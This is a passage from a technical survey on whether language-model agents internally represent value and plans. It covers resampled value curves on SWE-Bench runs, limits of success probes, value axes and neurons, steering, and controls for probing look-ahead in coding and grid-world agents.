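Shen and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified. The model solved 77 of the tasks every time and never solved 28. They estimated values along 47 failed runs, all from the 21 tasks that the model had solved two to six times.

In one of these runs, the agent tried to fix how matplotlib, a Python plotting library, spaces subfigures. At step 5 it read the class that defines subfigures, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided that a different class must handle the spacing and ran a harmless file search for it. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded, although the agent didn't edit any code until step 23. If the true chance of success had been the same at both steps, all nine successes would have come from step 5 about once in a thousand times. A fluke is somewhat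 more likely than that because the researchers were looking for the largest drop in the run.

Counting errors, repetitions or failing tests would have shown nothing unusual at step 6. The agent's written reasoning contained the wrong idea, but four language models that read the whole log as judges placed the mistake later, three at step 17 and one at step 49.

Over all 47 runs, only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. That comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because in simulations the full procedure found the exact step only 28 per cent of the time. Resampling before and after the steps that the judges had marked was more informative. The estimated value did not fall at 64 of 95 such steps, although with as few as 16 continuations on each side the test would miss small drops.

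The value curves also help explain why early probes rank attempts at the same task so poorly. The largest drop came within the first ten steps in only 11 of the 47 failed runs. Many of the others probably still had much of their initial value at step 10, in which case no probe at that step could have predicted that they would fail.

A full curve took 331 continuations on average, partly because finding the largest drop requires many points. Checking a probe at a single step takes fewer continuations per run. With 32 for each of 100 runs, the total is 3,200.

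The step limit also affects these values. In the study, 31 per cent of the continuations ran out of steps and were counted as failures. A falling curve can therefore mean that the agent has gone wrong or that it is running out of steps. Shen and colleagues repeated ten of the curves, allowing the full 100 steps from every prefix, and in six of them the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original place.

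### Compare continuing with starting again

A value of 0.75 at step 20 may be no better than the agent's chances on a fresh attempt. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, and fresh runs succeed 60 per cent of the time with 80 steps and 70 per cent with 100. An operator deciding whether to restart should compare 0.75 with 0.60, because the first 20 steps are already used. Comparing 0.75 with 0.70 shows whether those 20 steps were worth taking, because both routes then use 100 steps in total.

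Shen and colleagues compared restarting an agent with letting it continue. They restarted the agent 240 times at points where their estimates favoured a restart, and 39 per cent of the new runs succeeded, compared with an estimated 26 per cent if the original runs had continued.

Bulut makes the other comparison, for models solving maths problems. The advantage of a prefix of t tokens is

adv(t) = p(t; B) − R(t + B)

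where p is the success rate of continuations with B more tokens, and R is the success rate of fresh attempts with t + B tokens. Bulut set B to 1,024, plus an allowance for writing the answer, and cut solutions at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens. With two small models and 89 problems, there were 178 cases. A case counted as "prefix-limited" if continuations from some prefix succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time and beat fresh attempts by at least 0.5, and if fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens did not reach 75 per cent as well. Only one case qualified.

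In Bulut's data, most sudden rises in success rate marked the point at which the remaining work began to fit into 1,024 tokens, though such a rise can look like the moment when the model finds the right idea. When Bulut allowed 4,096 tokens in some of these cases, the model could solve the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens. Long prefixes still helped. In all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, continuing from a long prefix beat restarting, by a median of 0.31. Bulut concludes that a long prefix mostly saves computation and rarely leads to solutions that a fresh attempt could not find.

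The figure of 1 in 178 overstates how general the result is. The model never reached the threshold in 84 of the cases and reached it within 16 tokens in another 43, so only 51 cases had a later rise to explain. Some success rates also came from only four samples. A prefix with a true value of 0.5 yields at least three successes in four samples 31 per cent of the time, so Bulut collected more samples for ambiguous cases. Nobody has run the same test on a large reasoning model or a coding agent. Still, a jump in value is poor evidence that the model has just formed a plan unless a comparison with fresh attempts rules out the simpler explanation.

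### Why success labels cannot reveal a plan

All 32 continuations from step 20 start from the same activations, so a probe on those activations gives them all the same score. It can't rank the 24 that succeed above the 8 that fail, even if the activations contain the complete leap-year check.

Different prefixes can get different scores, and the best a success probe can do is rank prefixes by their value. Take 100 attempts at the date-parser bug, all cut at step 20. Half of them have a value of 0.8 and half have a value of 0.4:

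| Value at step 20 | Attempts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. A perfect reading of the value orders 40 × 30 = 1,200 correctly and 20 × 10 = 200 wrongly, and ties the other 1,000. Its AUROC is (1,200 + 500)/2,400, or 0.71, and no probe on the activations at step 20 can be expected to beat that. If all the values were between 0.55 and 0.65, the limit would be close to 0.5.

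Researchers can estimate this limit for their own data by scoring each prefix on the outcomes of half its continuations and testing those scores against the outcomes of the other half. Using the same continuations for both would make the limit look too high. A within-task AUROC of 0.52 is halfway from chance (0.50) to a limit of 0.54, but only one-fifteenth of the way to a limit of 0.80.

A real probe will usually fall short of the limit. Subhnil and colleagues point out that a probe trained on final outcomes estimates the chance of success given the activations. That chance equals the value of the prefix only if the activations keep all the information in the prefix relevant to the outcome.

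Two models could both have activations that allow a probe to reach the limit. One represents the leap-year check at step 20, calculates which tests it would pass and bases its estimate on that. The other doesn't represent the future edit, but it has learned from the bug fixes in its training data how often positions like this one end in success. Both models assign 0.8 to the same 50 attempts and 0.4 to the rest. A probe on either model scores 0.71, with the same errors on the same runs. More runs or a better probe wouldn't distinguish the models, because they don't differ in anything the labels record.

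Researchers can match prefixes on value only approximately, because an estimate from 32 continuations has a wide margin of error. A success probe that scores above 0.5 on the matched prefixes may therefore be detecting the remaining differences in value.

### Learned evaluation and look-ahead in games

The two imagined models correspond to two standard methods in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. The first method is to learn a value function, which estimates the reward that the program can expect from a given state, such as a position in a game. A common training rule, temporal-difference learning, compares each estimate with the next one. If the program rates a position 0.6 and the position after its next move 0.8, the rule raises the first estimate slightly, say to 0.62. After training, the program rates a new position in one calculation, based on what happened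 after similar positions in training, without generating any future positions.

The second method is look-ahead search. The program generates the positions that could follow each move, rates them, and works backwards to rate the current position. If a position rated 0.6 leads to a trap two moves later, search can find the trap and lower the rating to 0.1. A learned value function can give the lower rating only if it has learned to recognise positions with that kind of trap.

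The two methods can produce very similar ratings. Maesumi (2020), in *Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead*, trained a neural network to rate chess positions and paired it with a shallow search. The program suggested moves as strong as those of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, in about 83 per cent of the sample positions. Maesumi describes the network as having encoded some knowledge that normally comes from look-ahead. Good ratings alone therefore don't show how much a program searches when it plays.

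A probe trained on outcomes may also construct a value estimate that the language model itself never uses. Subhnil and colleagues compared two kinds of wrong answer to maths problems. In the first kind, the model could still have recovered at any point. In the second, a particular step had made recovery nearly impossible, so the value at the end was lower. A probe trained on whether answers were right gave the second kind the higher score in 76 per cent of pairs, even though it was fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A probe trained mainly on success rates from resampling did so in only 40 per cent. Both probes read the same layers of the same 8-billion-parameter model, but they differed in other details of training besides the labels, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Still, if a change in training can reverse the order, neither order can simply reflect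 the model's own estimate of value.

### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a value signal in Qwen3-8B without training on the outcomes of real tasks. They used a guessing game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games in the style of Qwen3-8B, with the player discovering the rule at a point the researchers had chosen.

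The direction comes from the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule. For the dash rule, Jiang and colleagues averaged Qwen's activations over the tokens after the dash and subtracted the average over the tokens before it. The value axis is the mean of these differences across all the games. To score a text, they averaged the cosine similarity between its activations and the axis.

On 25 rules that they had held out, the axis separated tokens after the rule was satisfied from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95. This is a much easier task than predicting success. The "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position could also do well. Tests on other kinds of text are better evidence that the axis has something to do with value:

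- **Confidence:** Jiang and colleagues had the model answer 455 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The score just before the reply separated questions where it usually said yes from those where it usually said no, with an AUROC above 0.75.
- **Backtracking:** Solutions containing phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually" had lower scores on average, and the score dropped sharply just before the model changed course.
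- **Code:** Correct solutions to 225 programming problems tended to score higher than damaged versions of the same solutions.

The confidence result is about the model's stated confidence, which may differ from its real chance of being right. In the code result, shuffling the lines of a program produced the largest difference, at 1.05 standard deviations. Replacing the variable names with single letters produced the second largest, at 0.69, although this doesn't stop a program from working. Real bugs and syntax errors were harder to distinguish. The axis may therefore track whether the code looks well written at least as much as whether it will pass.

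Things unrelated to success can also shift the signal. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. The preferred word then scored highest among the options in 36 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent. When they told such models to use the preferred word in variable names, the models wrote fewer comments in their code, as a more confident model would. Naming a variable "grapefruit" doesn't make a program more likely to work, so the axis cannot accurately estimate success in every setting.

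### What steering shows

Jiang and colleagues then added the axis to the model's activations as it worked. This made the model more likely to say that a partial solution would turn out to be correct. The model also backtracked less and wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Subtracting the axis had the opposite effects. When they asked whether the solution was *incorrect*, adding the axis made the model less likely to answer "yes", so the axis doesn't just promote the word "yes".

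Changing the signal changes how persistent the model is, so the model's later computations respond to the signal. A probe could not have established this. If the date-parser agent has a similar axis, raising the signal might keep it working on the validation function, and lowering it might lead it to look elsewhere.

But the experimenter adds the same vector in every task, so it can't specify a leap-year check in one and an algebraic substitution in another. Those details have to come from other activations. If someone moved a car's fuel gauge towards empty, the driver would go to a petrol station, but the gauge doesn't contain the route. Steering for persistence shows that a signal influences whether the model continues, but not whether the model has represented what it is working towards.

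### A small set of value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value in single entries of the activation vector, which they call neurons. They trained a small network on the activations by temporal-difference learning, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The network predicted success about as well as before from fewer than 1 per cent of the entries.

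The main test uses activations from before the model starts to answer, so it measures how hard the question is for the model. Across four models and two benchmarks, its AUROC averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues also set the top 1 per cent of these neurons to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one early layer at a time. The model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Removing random neurons made little difference, and removing the value neurons from one layer barely affected the recall of facts. These results look like strong evidence that the model uses the value neurons, although Xu and colleagues caution that these neurons may overlap with entries that have unusually large activations. Deleting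 those entries could disrupt long calculations whatever they encode.

Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring how a single attempt is going. They estimated the value at each paragraph break by resampling, and trained a probe to predict the change from one break to the next. They call the neurons this probe relies on dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. Difficulty can still confound this test, because they kept only changes larger than 0.3. An answer that starts with a value of 0.1 can't fall by that much, so its first large change must be a rise.

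Using the probe to choose between continuations removes this problem. Each model wrote four candidates for the next paragraph, the probe picked one, and the process repeated. Average accuracy over the three models was 72.3 per cent, against 66.1 per cent when the choice was random. All four candidates follow the same prefix, so the difficulty of the question can't explain why the probe's choices were better. The activations after a paragraph seem to carry information about whether that paragraph helped. Either of the two imagined models could carry this information.

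### Knowing the better action and taking another

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, measured the value of each available action. In WebShop, the simulated shop, they ran 40 continuations after each click on pages where the agent could choose between at least two products. A linear probe then compared the activations at the two product names before the agent chose, and picked the better click about 80 per cent of the time.

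The agents often clicked on the worse product anyway. Across three models, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 40 to 44 per cent of cases, and the reverse happened in 8 to 13 per cent. In a second environment, a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 34 to 58 per cent of states, and the reverse happened in less than 2 per cent.

The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on the correct ranking and did not train the agent. They also defined value differently in the grid, as the length of the shortest known path to the goal. This measures what a competent agent could achieve from a given position, whereas the value of a prefix measures what this agent will achieve. The two measures differ greatly for Qwen2.5-7B, which reached the goal on only 13 per cent of the maps.

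Steering along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the agents' choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with directions learned from how the activations change when the actions' values change. They used the probe to choose the better action and these directions to promote it, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on 100 new maps from 14 to 30 per cent. The directions from which a probe can read value may therefore differ from those that influence behaviour, so a failure to steer along a probe's direction doesn't show that the model ignores value.

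*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in 200 runs by GPT-OSS-20B, with 3,194 decisions. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. The researchers used probes to estimate where the agent "believed" it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is how much value the agent loses, under those estimates, by making its actual move instead of the best one.

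The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes became less certain of the agent's position after reasoning, so a clearer representation of the grid does not explain the improvement. However, the size of the gap depends on the inferred values, which were rough. They predicted the agent's move in new states 29 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so part of the fall in the gap may come from using different values to measure it.

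They also tested whether they could control the agent through activations that show how decided it is. A probe on the last tokens of the reasoning could predict how strongly the model favoured one move over the others, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on the length of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, as often as adding a random direction did. Editing the text to include a sentence asserting that the second-choice move was correct worked far better. It changed the choice in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7. Experimenters may be able to read a model's decision state without being able to use it to control the decision, although these results show only that these particular activation edits didn't work.

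### When a value estimate comes from look-ahead

The argument about success labels does not rule out look-ahead, since a model may judge value accurately *because* it looks ahead. A chess player who likes a position may have worked out several moves, and the same could be true of a coding agent. The question is what evidence would show that the value signal depends on look-ahead.

Chess networks provide the best example so far. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the part of the engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves without a search program. The researchers chose tactical puzzles that are hard to judge without considering later moves. In positions where the network had found a single best line, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. By intervening on the network, they found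 that activations at the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose. They also found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to positions up to seven moves ahead and found that how far the network looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

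This evidence is convincing because it identifies particular future moves and shows that they affect the present choice. But it doesn't show that look-ahead always decides the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a follow-up study, argues that habits learned in training can override look-ahead.

The closest result for language models in these value studies comes from Luo and colleagues' grid. When a known obstacle forces a detour, counting the rows and columns to the goal ranks the moves incorrectly, but the probe still ranked them correctly. The activations must therefore contain more than that count, though they may not contain a route. A probe might rank many moves correctly by learning that moves next to an obstacle tend to be bad, so a probe trained on the raw map would be a harder baseline. A more demanding test would block a single cell several steps away, on the only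 short route, and check whether the decoded value of the first move falls by the right amount.

An experimenter could run a similar experiment on the date-parser agent. Suppose the agent has read a helper function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. An edit that calls the helper will fail a test for that year, while an edit with its own leap-year rule will pass. The experimenter corrects the helper in both the code and the log, then measures how much the agent's value signal rises. If the signal comes from looking ahead to a particular edit, it should rise mainly in attempts where the activations represent an edit that calls the helper, and removing that representation should eliminate the rise. If the signal only reflects a general impression that the code looks better, it should rise by about the same amount whichever edit is coming.

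## Predict specific future steps instead of success

Suppose two attempts at the date-parser bug both have a value of 0.75 at step 20. One agent is about to add the leap-year check to the validation function, and the other is about to put it in a separate helper function. Because the values are equal, a success probe cannot tell the attempts apart. A probe trained to predict which function the agent edits next might distinguish them, and it could not do so just by detecting that the run is going well.

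Labels for specific future steps can also be easy to guess. Most attempts may edit the same function, or the last tool output may name the function the model will edit. A good label is one that these guesses often get wrong.

### Check that there is a choice to predict

A future choice may depend on tokens that the program has not sampled yet. The continuations that researchers use to measure value also show how much of the choice is still open. Suppose ten attempts have the same value at step 20, and the experimenter continues each of them 40 times:

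| Attempts | Value | Continuations that edit the validation function first | Continuations that edit the helper first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 0.75 | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| F to J | 0.75 | 4 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Guessing from the value is right half the time. The best possible probe predicts the validation function for A to E and the helper for F to J, and is right 90 per cent of the time. If each of the ten attempts split 20 to 20, no probe could beat 50 per cent, and a score at chance would only mean that the agent had not settled on a function by step 20.

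The label works best when continuations of the same attempt mostly agree but those of different attempts differ. Even then, a score of 90 per cent wouldn't establish foresight, because the agents in A to E may have the validation function open.

### Guesses that a script can make from the log

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a script can guess an agent's next target. In the 499 runs, an agent searched a repository for the files it would have to change to fix a bug. In about a third of the steps, the agent returned to something it had already visited, which is easy to guess from its history, so the researchers scored the guesses on 341 steps where the agent visited something new.

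Of these new targets, 69 per cent had already appeared in earlier tool output. A script that ranked the paths in the latest tool output had the right one among its top three guesses 33 per cent of the time. Guessing the files that agents visit most often in that repository succeeded 7 per cent of the time, and guessing from the dependencies between files succeeded 6 per cent of the time. A probe that scored 30 per cent would therefore do worse than the script, even though it would do much better than the other two methods.

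The other 31 per cent of the new targets are a harder test, because a script that copies paths from tool output always fails on them. But the bug report may still include the file's name, and the model may have learned the layout of a well-known project like Django in training. The study therefore still needs a second model that is given the same text.

A visible cue can also predict which of two equally good routes an agent will take. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with two shortest routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, so a script that always predicts the route with the key would be right more than half the time. Leaving out the key removes this cue, and mirroring half of the grids balances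 any general preference for left or right.

| Label | Easy guess | How to make the guess fail |
|---|---|---|
| Next file | A file in the latest tool output | Keep only files that the log has not named |
| Next function to edit | The function that most attempts edit | Compare attempts at the same task and balance the choices |
| Route through a grid | The shortest route | Use grids with two shortest routes, and mirror half of them |
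| Final answer | A first impression of the question | Use questions where one small change reverses the answer |
| Length of the reasoning | The length of the input | Use tasks where the two lengths are unrelated |

### Answers, upcoming words and length

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* compares three labels for a probe to predict from the same written reasoning: the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length. The probe is a small network that transforms an activation and passes the result through the model's output matrix. The researchers tested it on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained on those tasks.

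In one task, parity, the model must determine whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. One more occurrence reverses the answer, so a rough impression of the list doesn't help predict it. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 for both models, where chance is 0.5. Once the model had counted the last digit, this rose to 0.97 for the trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. In another task, Cycle, the model must determine whether two points in a graph belong to the same loop. The probe could read the answer only after the reasoning had followed a complete path or loop.

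The researchers conclude that the models have a "myopic horizon", and the evidence is strong for final answers to these tasks. But the models did little better than chance on parity when they had to answer without reasoning, so there was probably no early answer for a probe to find. The parity result shows that the model doesn't know the outcome in advance. It could still plan to go through the digits in order and then report whether the count is even.

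On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the probe could often guess the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. On almost all the tasks, however, this early guess was less accurate than the model's answer without reasoning, so a quick initial answer is enough to explain it. The guess can still help decide when to skip reasoning. When Qwen3-32B skipped it wherever the probe was confident within five tokens, the model answered 16 per cent of the commonsense questions directly, but none of the parity questions. Average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

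Using the trained model's activations, the probe ranked the correct token among its top five more than half the time for the next two tokens. Beyond that, accuracy declined on most tasks and held up mainly on parity and Cycle, where the written reasoning follows a fixed pattern. A program that had seen a few examples of the pattern could predict many of the same tokens, so the probe's accuracy on later tokens may come from repetitive text.

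The total length of the reasoning looked predictable from the start on parity and on Subsum, which asks for the largest sum of a subsequence. In both tasks, longer lists need more steps, and the list's length is available in the input. On Cycle, the length of the reasoning depends on the distance between the two points, and the prediction was unreliable. Results from parity and Subsum alone might have suggested that the model plans its whole argument before it starts.

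### Predicting ten moves at once

Arghal and colleagues tested a label closer to an agent's actual plan. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a complete map and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, some open and some with walls. They took activations from three tokens just before the model began to reason and three just before it gave its first move.

A decoder then predicted the agent's next ten moves from these activations. It predicted all ten at once, because a decoder that saw its own earlier predictions could use them to fill in a plausible route. A prediction of length N counted as correct only if all N moves matched the agent's. With four possible moves, random guessing succeeds with probability 0.25^N.

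| Moves that must match | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.49% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | lower than before reasoning | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | lower than before reasoning | 0.006% |

The activations after reasoning gave better predictions than those before it for up to four moves, but worse predictions for five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the overall route towards the next move.

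They also varied the size of the decoder, because a large decoder might work out the route by itself. If so, larger decoders should do better, but after reasoning, a two-layer decoder beat a four-layer one. This counts against the decoder solving whole mazes, but it could still have learned a simple rule, such as moving towards the goal, which takes very little capacity.

### What a predictor with the map would score

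A score of 7.3 per cent for five moves is about 75 times the random baseline, but that baseline ignores the map, which is in the prompt. The agent usually takes a shortest route, with 97 per cent of its moves optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Other probes on its activations located both the agent and the goal to within two cells on average. A decoder could beat the random baseline by combining this information with what it has learned about typical routes, without detecting anything about the route this agent has chosen.

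A fairer baseline calculates the shortest routes and chooses at random when several are equally short. Its score depends heavily on the grid:

- **One shortest route:** If the agent makes the best move 87 per cent of the time, roughly its average over the five grid sizes, the baseline gets five moves right with probability 0.87⁵, or about 50 per cent.
- **Two equally good moves at every step:** Even if the agent always makes one of the two, the baseline gets five moves right with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

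The decoder's 7.3 per cent lies between these figures, so it might be better or worse than the map alone, depending on the mix of grids. (Both calculations treat the five moves as independent.)

An even cruder predictor could do about as well as the decoder at long horizons. Suppose it gets the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time, as the decoder did before reasoning, and then predicts that the agent will keep moving in the same direction. If the agent repeats its previous move with probability s, the predictor gets N moves right with probability 0.415 × s^(N−1). With s = 0.65, that gives 7.4 per cent for five moves, 4.8 for six and 3.1 for seven, close to the decoder's 7.3, 5.0 and 3.8.

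The value of s here is a guess chosen to fit, and it may be wrong. With the better first-move prediction after reasoning, the same rule would get five moves right about 12 per cent of the time, which is higher than the decoder's accuracy. The agent may turn more often than s implies, or the decoder may not have learned the rule. Counting the turns in the recorded runs would determine s.

The cleanest comparison uses only positions where two first moves are equally good. A predictor given the map is right half the time there, or slightly more if it also accounts for the agent's habits. A decoder that did clearly better would have information about this agent's choice, but that wouldn't show that the agent uses the information. When Arghal and colleagues patched activations at the tokens the decoder reads, one layer at a time, the agent's moves didn't change.

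### Routes that the model does not take

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe on a label. They compress each set of activations into one of a limited number of codes, then measure how much the codes for the prompt reveal about the codes for later tokens. The measure is mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

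The sum runs over all pairs of codes. If A and B each have two equally common codes, I is 1 bit when each code of A always occurs with the same code of B, and 0 when A and B are independent. The team only compares values of I with each other, because the absolute values depend on the number of codes.

They trained small language models on several kinds of data. In models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's activations were most informative about the next token, and the mutual information fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. But in models that had to find a four-node path through a graph from a shuffled list of its edges, the prompt's activations were more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first.

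Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. But the second intermediate node is next to the goal, so the model can narrow it down with one lookup of the edges that contain the goal, without information about the rest of the path. The measure avoids the problem of a probe learning the task on its own, but the prompt's activations and the later ones can share information without a plan because both depend on the same graph.

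Another experiment used graphs with two correct paths and a decoy, none of which shared intermediate nodes. When the model solved the task, its activations on the prompt contained more information about the correct path it did not write than about the decoy. The ratio was 7.60 for four-node paths and 1.45 for six-node paths, where the model was right only 60 per cent of the time.

The model therefore represents more than the route it takes, so a route decoded from it may not be its plan. The figures do not show that the model has decided between the two correct paths. Showing that would require the ratio between the correct path it goes on to write and the one it leaves out.

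### Features that help now and later

The same confusion arises when a probe predicts a specific later word. In a sentence about a hospital, the model may represent the topic because it helps predict the next word. The topic also makes "doctor" more likely twenty words later, so a probe can use it to predict "doctor" even if the model did nothing to prepare for that word.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such features breadcrumbs. The model computes them to predict the next token, and they happen to be useful later. The alternative is pre-caching, where the model has learned to compute features now because they help predict later tokens, even if they don't help with the next one.

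*Myopic training* tests for pre-caching, in which a model learns to compute information early because it will help predict later tokens. In normal training, an error at token 50 also changes how the model computes its activations at token 10, because token 50 can draw on them. Myopic training blocks this influence. The model still learns to use the earlier activations at token 50, but it cannot learn to make them more useful for token 50, so any help they provide is a by-product. The resulting loss in performance compared with normal training, called the myopia gap, measures the benefit of pre-caching.

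Wu and colleagues first built a task that practically requires pre-caching. At most positions the model only has to repeat the current number, but at random positions it has to add up the sines of ten times each of the last ten numbers. A small model can't easily calculate ten sines at once, so it helps to calculate one at each position and store it. The error was between 0.003 and 0.096 with normal training, depending on how often the sum came up, and between 0.97 and 1.26 with myopic training. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26.

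On ordinary text, the gap in loss between normal and myopic training was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. The gap grew with model size in a series of models up to 2.8 billion parameters, all far smaller than today's leading models.

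Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 2.53 and 3.29. They also explain why pre-caching can matter without foresight. To continue a repeated phrase, a model can record at each token which token came before it, so that it can later find where to copy from. This record may be useless for predicting the next word, but it describes the past rather than a future step.

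They then asked which kind of feature supports look-ahead in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model. For each feature, they deleted it at one token and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

A high Q suggests pre-caching. The researchers also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions the map relied on. This alignment correlated negatively with Q at every distance. The features most useful for predicting later words tended to mainly affect the next word, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts.

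This is good evidence that a score for upcoming tokens in ordinary text doesn't require preparation, but weaker evidence about agents that write code. Rofin and colleagues found that features related to code and other formal text were unusually common among those with very high or very low Q, and a map trained on general text may miss a plan that is rarely active.

Breadcrumbs are also compatible with planning in the strict sense. In the "accountant" example, the representation of the planned word immediately helps the model choose "an" over "a". This representation would therefore strongly affect the next token and perhaps have a low Q, even though it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Whether a feature represents a future step is a separate question from whether the model prepares it for later.

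### Reading the next word instead of the decision

A probe meant to detect a later decision may only detect the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles where the model discusses several candidates before it answers. They selected runs where the model named a wrong candidate before the right one but still answered correctly, and took the activation just before it first named a wrong candidate. They trained two probes on these activations, one to predict the name about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

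For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent for guessing. A probe could identify the answer only 18 per cent of the time sixteen tokens before the model's conclusion named it, but 86 per cent of the time one token before. A study that measured only one token before the answer could easily mistake information about the next word for evidence of a decision.

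The opposite happened when Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions and the probes could draw on all the reasoning so far. Where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option beat its own by 23. The final-answer probe could predict the answer even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent of the time, so it was detecting the model's answer rather than the correct one.

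The two experiments differ in model, task and type of probe, and Han and colleagues could not establish which difference matters. Their control is still easy to copy. A researcher who trains a probe for the date-parser agent's next edit at step 20 should also train one for the next function name the agent writes. If the two names differ and only the second probe succeeds, there is no evidence that the agent has settled on the edit.

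### Plans that are already in the text

If the date-parser agent writes at step 15 that it will put the check in the validation function, a probe at step 20 may predict that edit just by decoding the sentence the agent already wrote.

In the grid study, the decoder's score rises from 41.5 to 66.49 per cent after the model reasons. This rise may come from the reasoning text, because by then the model is almost certain of its next move and has probably named it. Someone who read the reasoning could probably do better than the decoder.

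One control is to probe before the model has written anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted with high confidence whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before its first reasoning token. Steering the model's activations along the decision's direction changed its behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. A written plan can't explain the early predictions, but the question might, because some requests obviously need a tool. This result therefore also needs a question-only baseline.

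*Why2Speak* (2026) uses such a text baseline for probes trained to predict whether a model will decide to intervene. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline. When the model reasoned first, the probe's AUROC stayed close to the baseline's for most of the reasoning, then rose sharply to 0.976 at the end. Without the baseline, the scores during the reasoning could have looked like evidence of an early decision.

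The 0.997 also warrants some caution, because a model that answers without reasoning is about to write its decision. The probe may just be detecting the next word, as in Han and colleagues' puzzles. A better test of an agent without written reasoning would be to predict an edit several steps ahead, with tool calls and their output in between.

Switching off the reasoning also changes the agent, which may fail at tasks it would otherwise solve, as the models did on parity, or choose its steps differently. If the probe still predicts the later edit, the model must carry the relevant information without writing a plan. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may need the written reasoning to form a plan. A less drastic control keeps the reasoning, tests the probe only on prefixes where neither the agent nor a tool has named the edit, and compares the probe with a strong language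 model that reads the same text.

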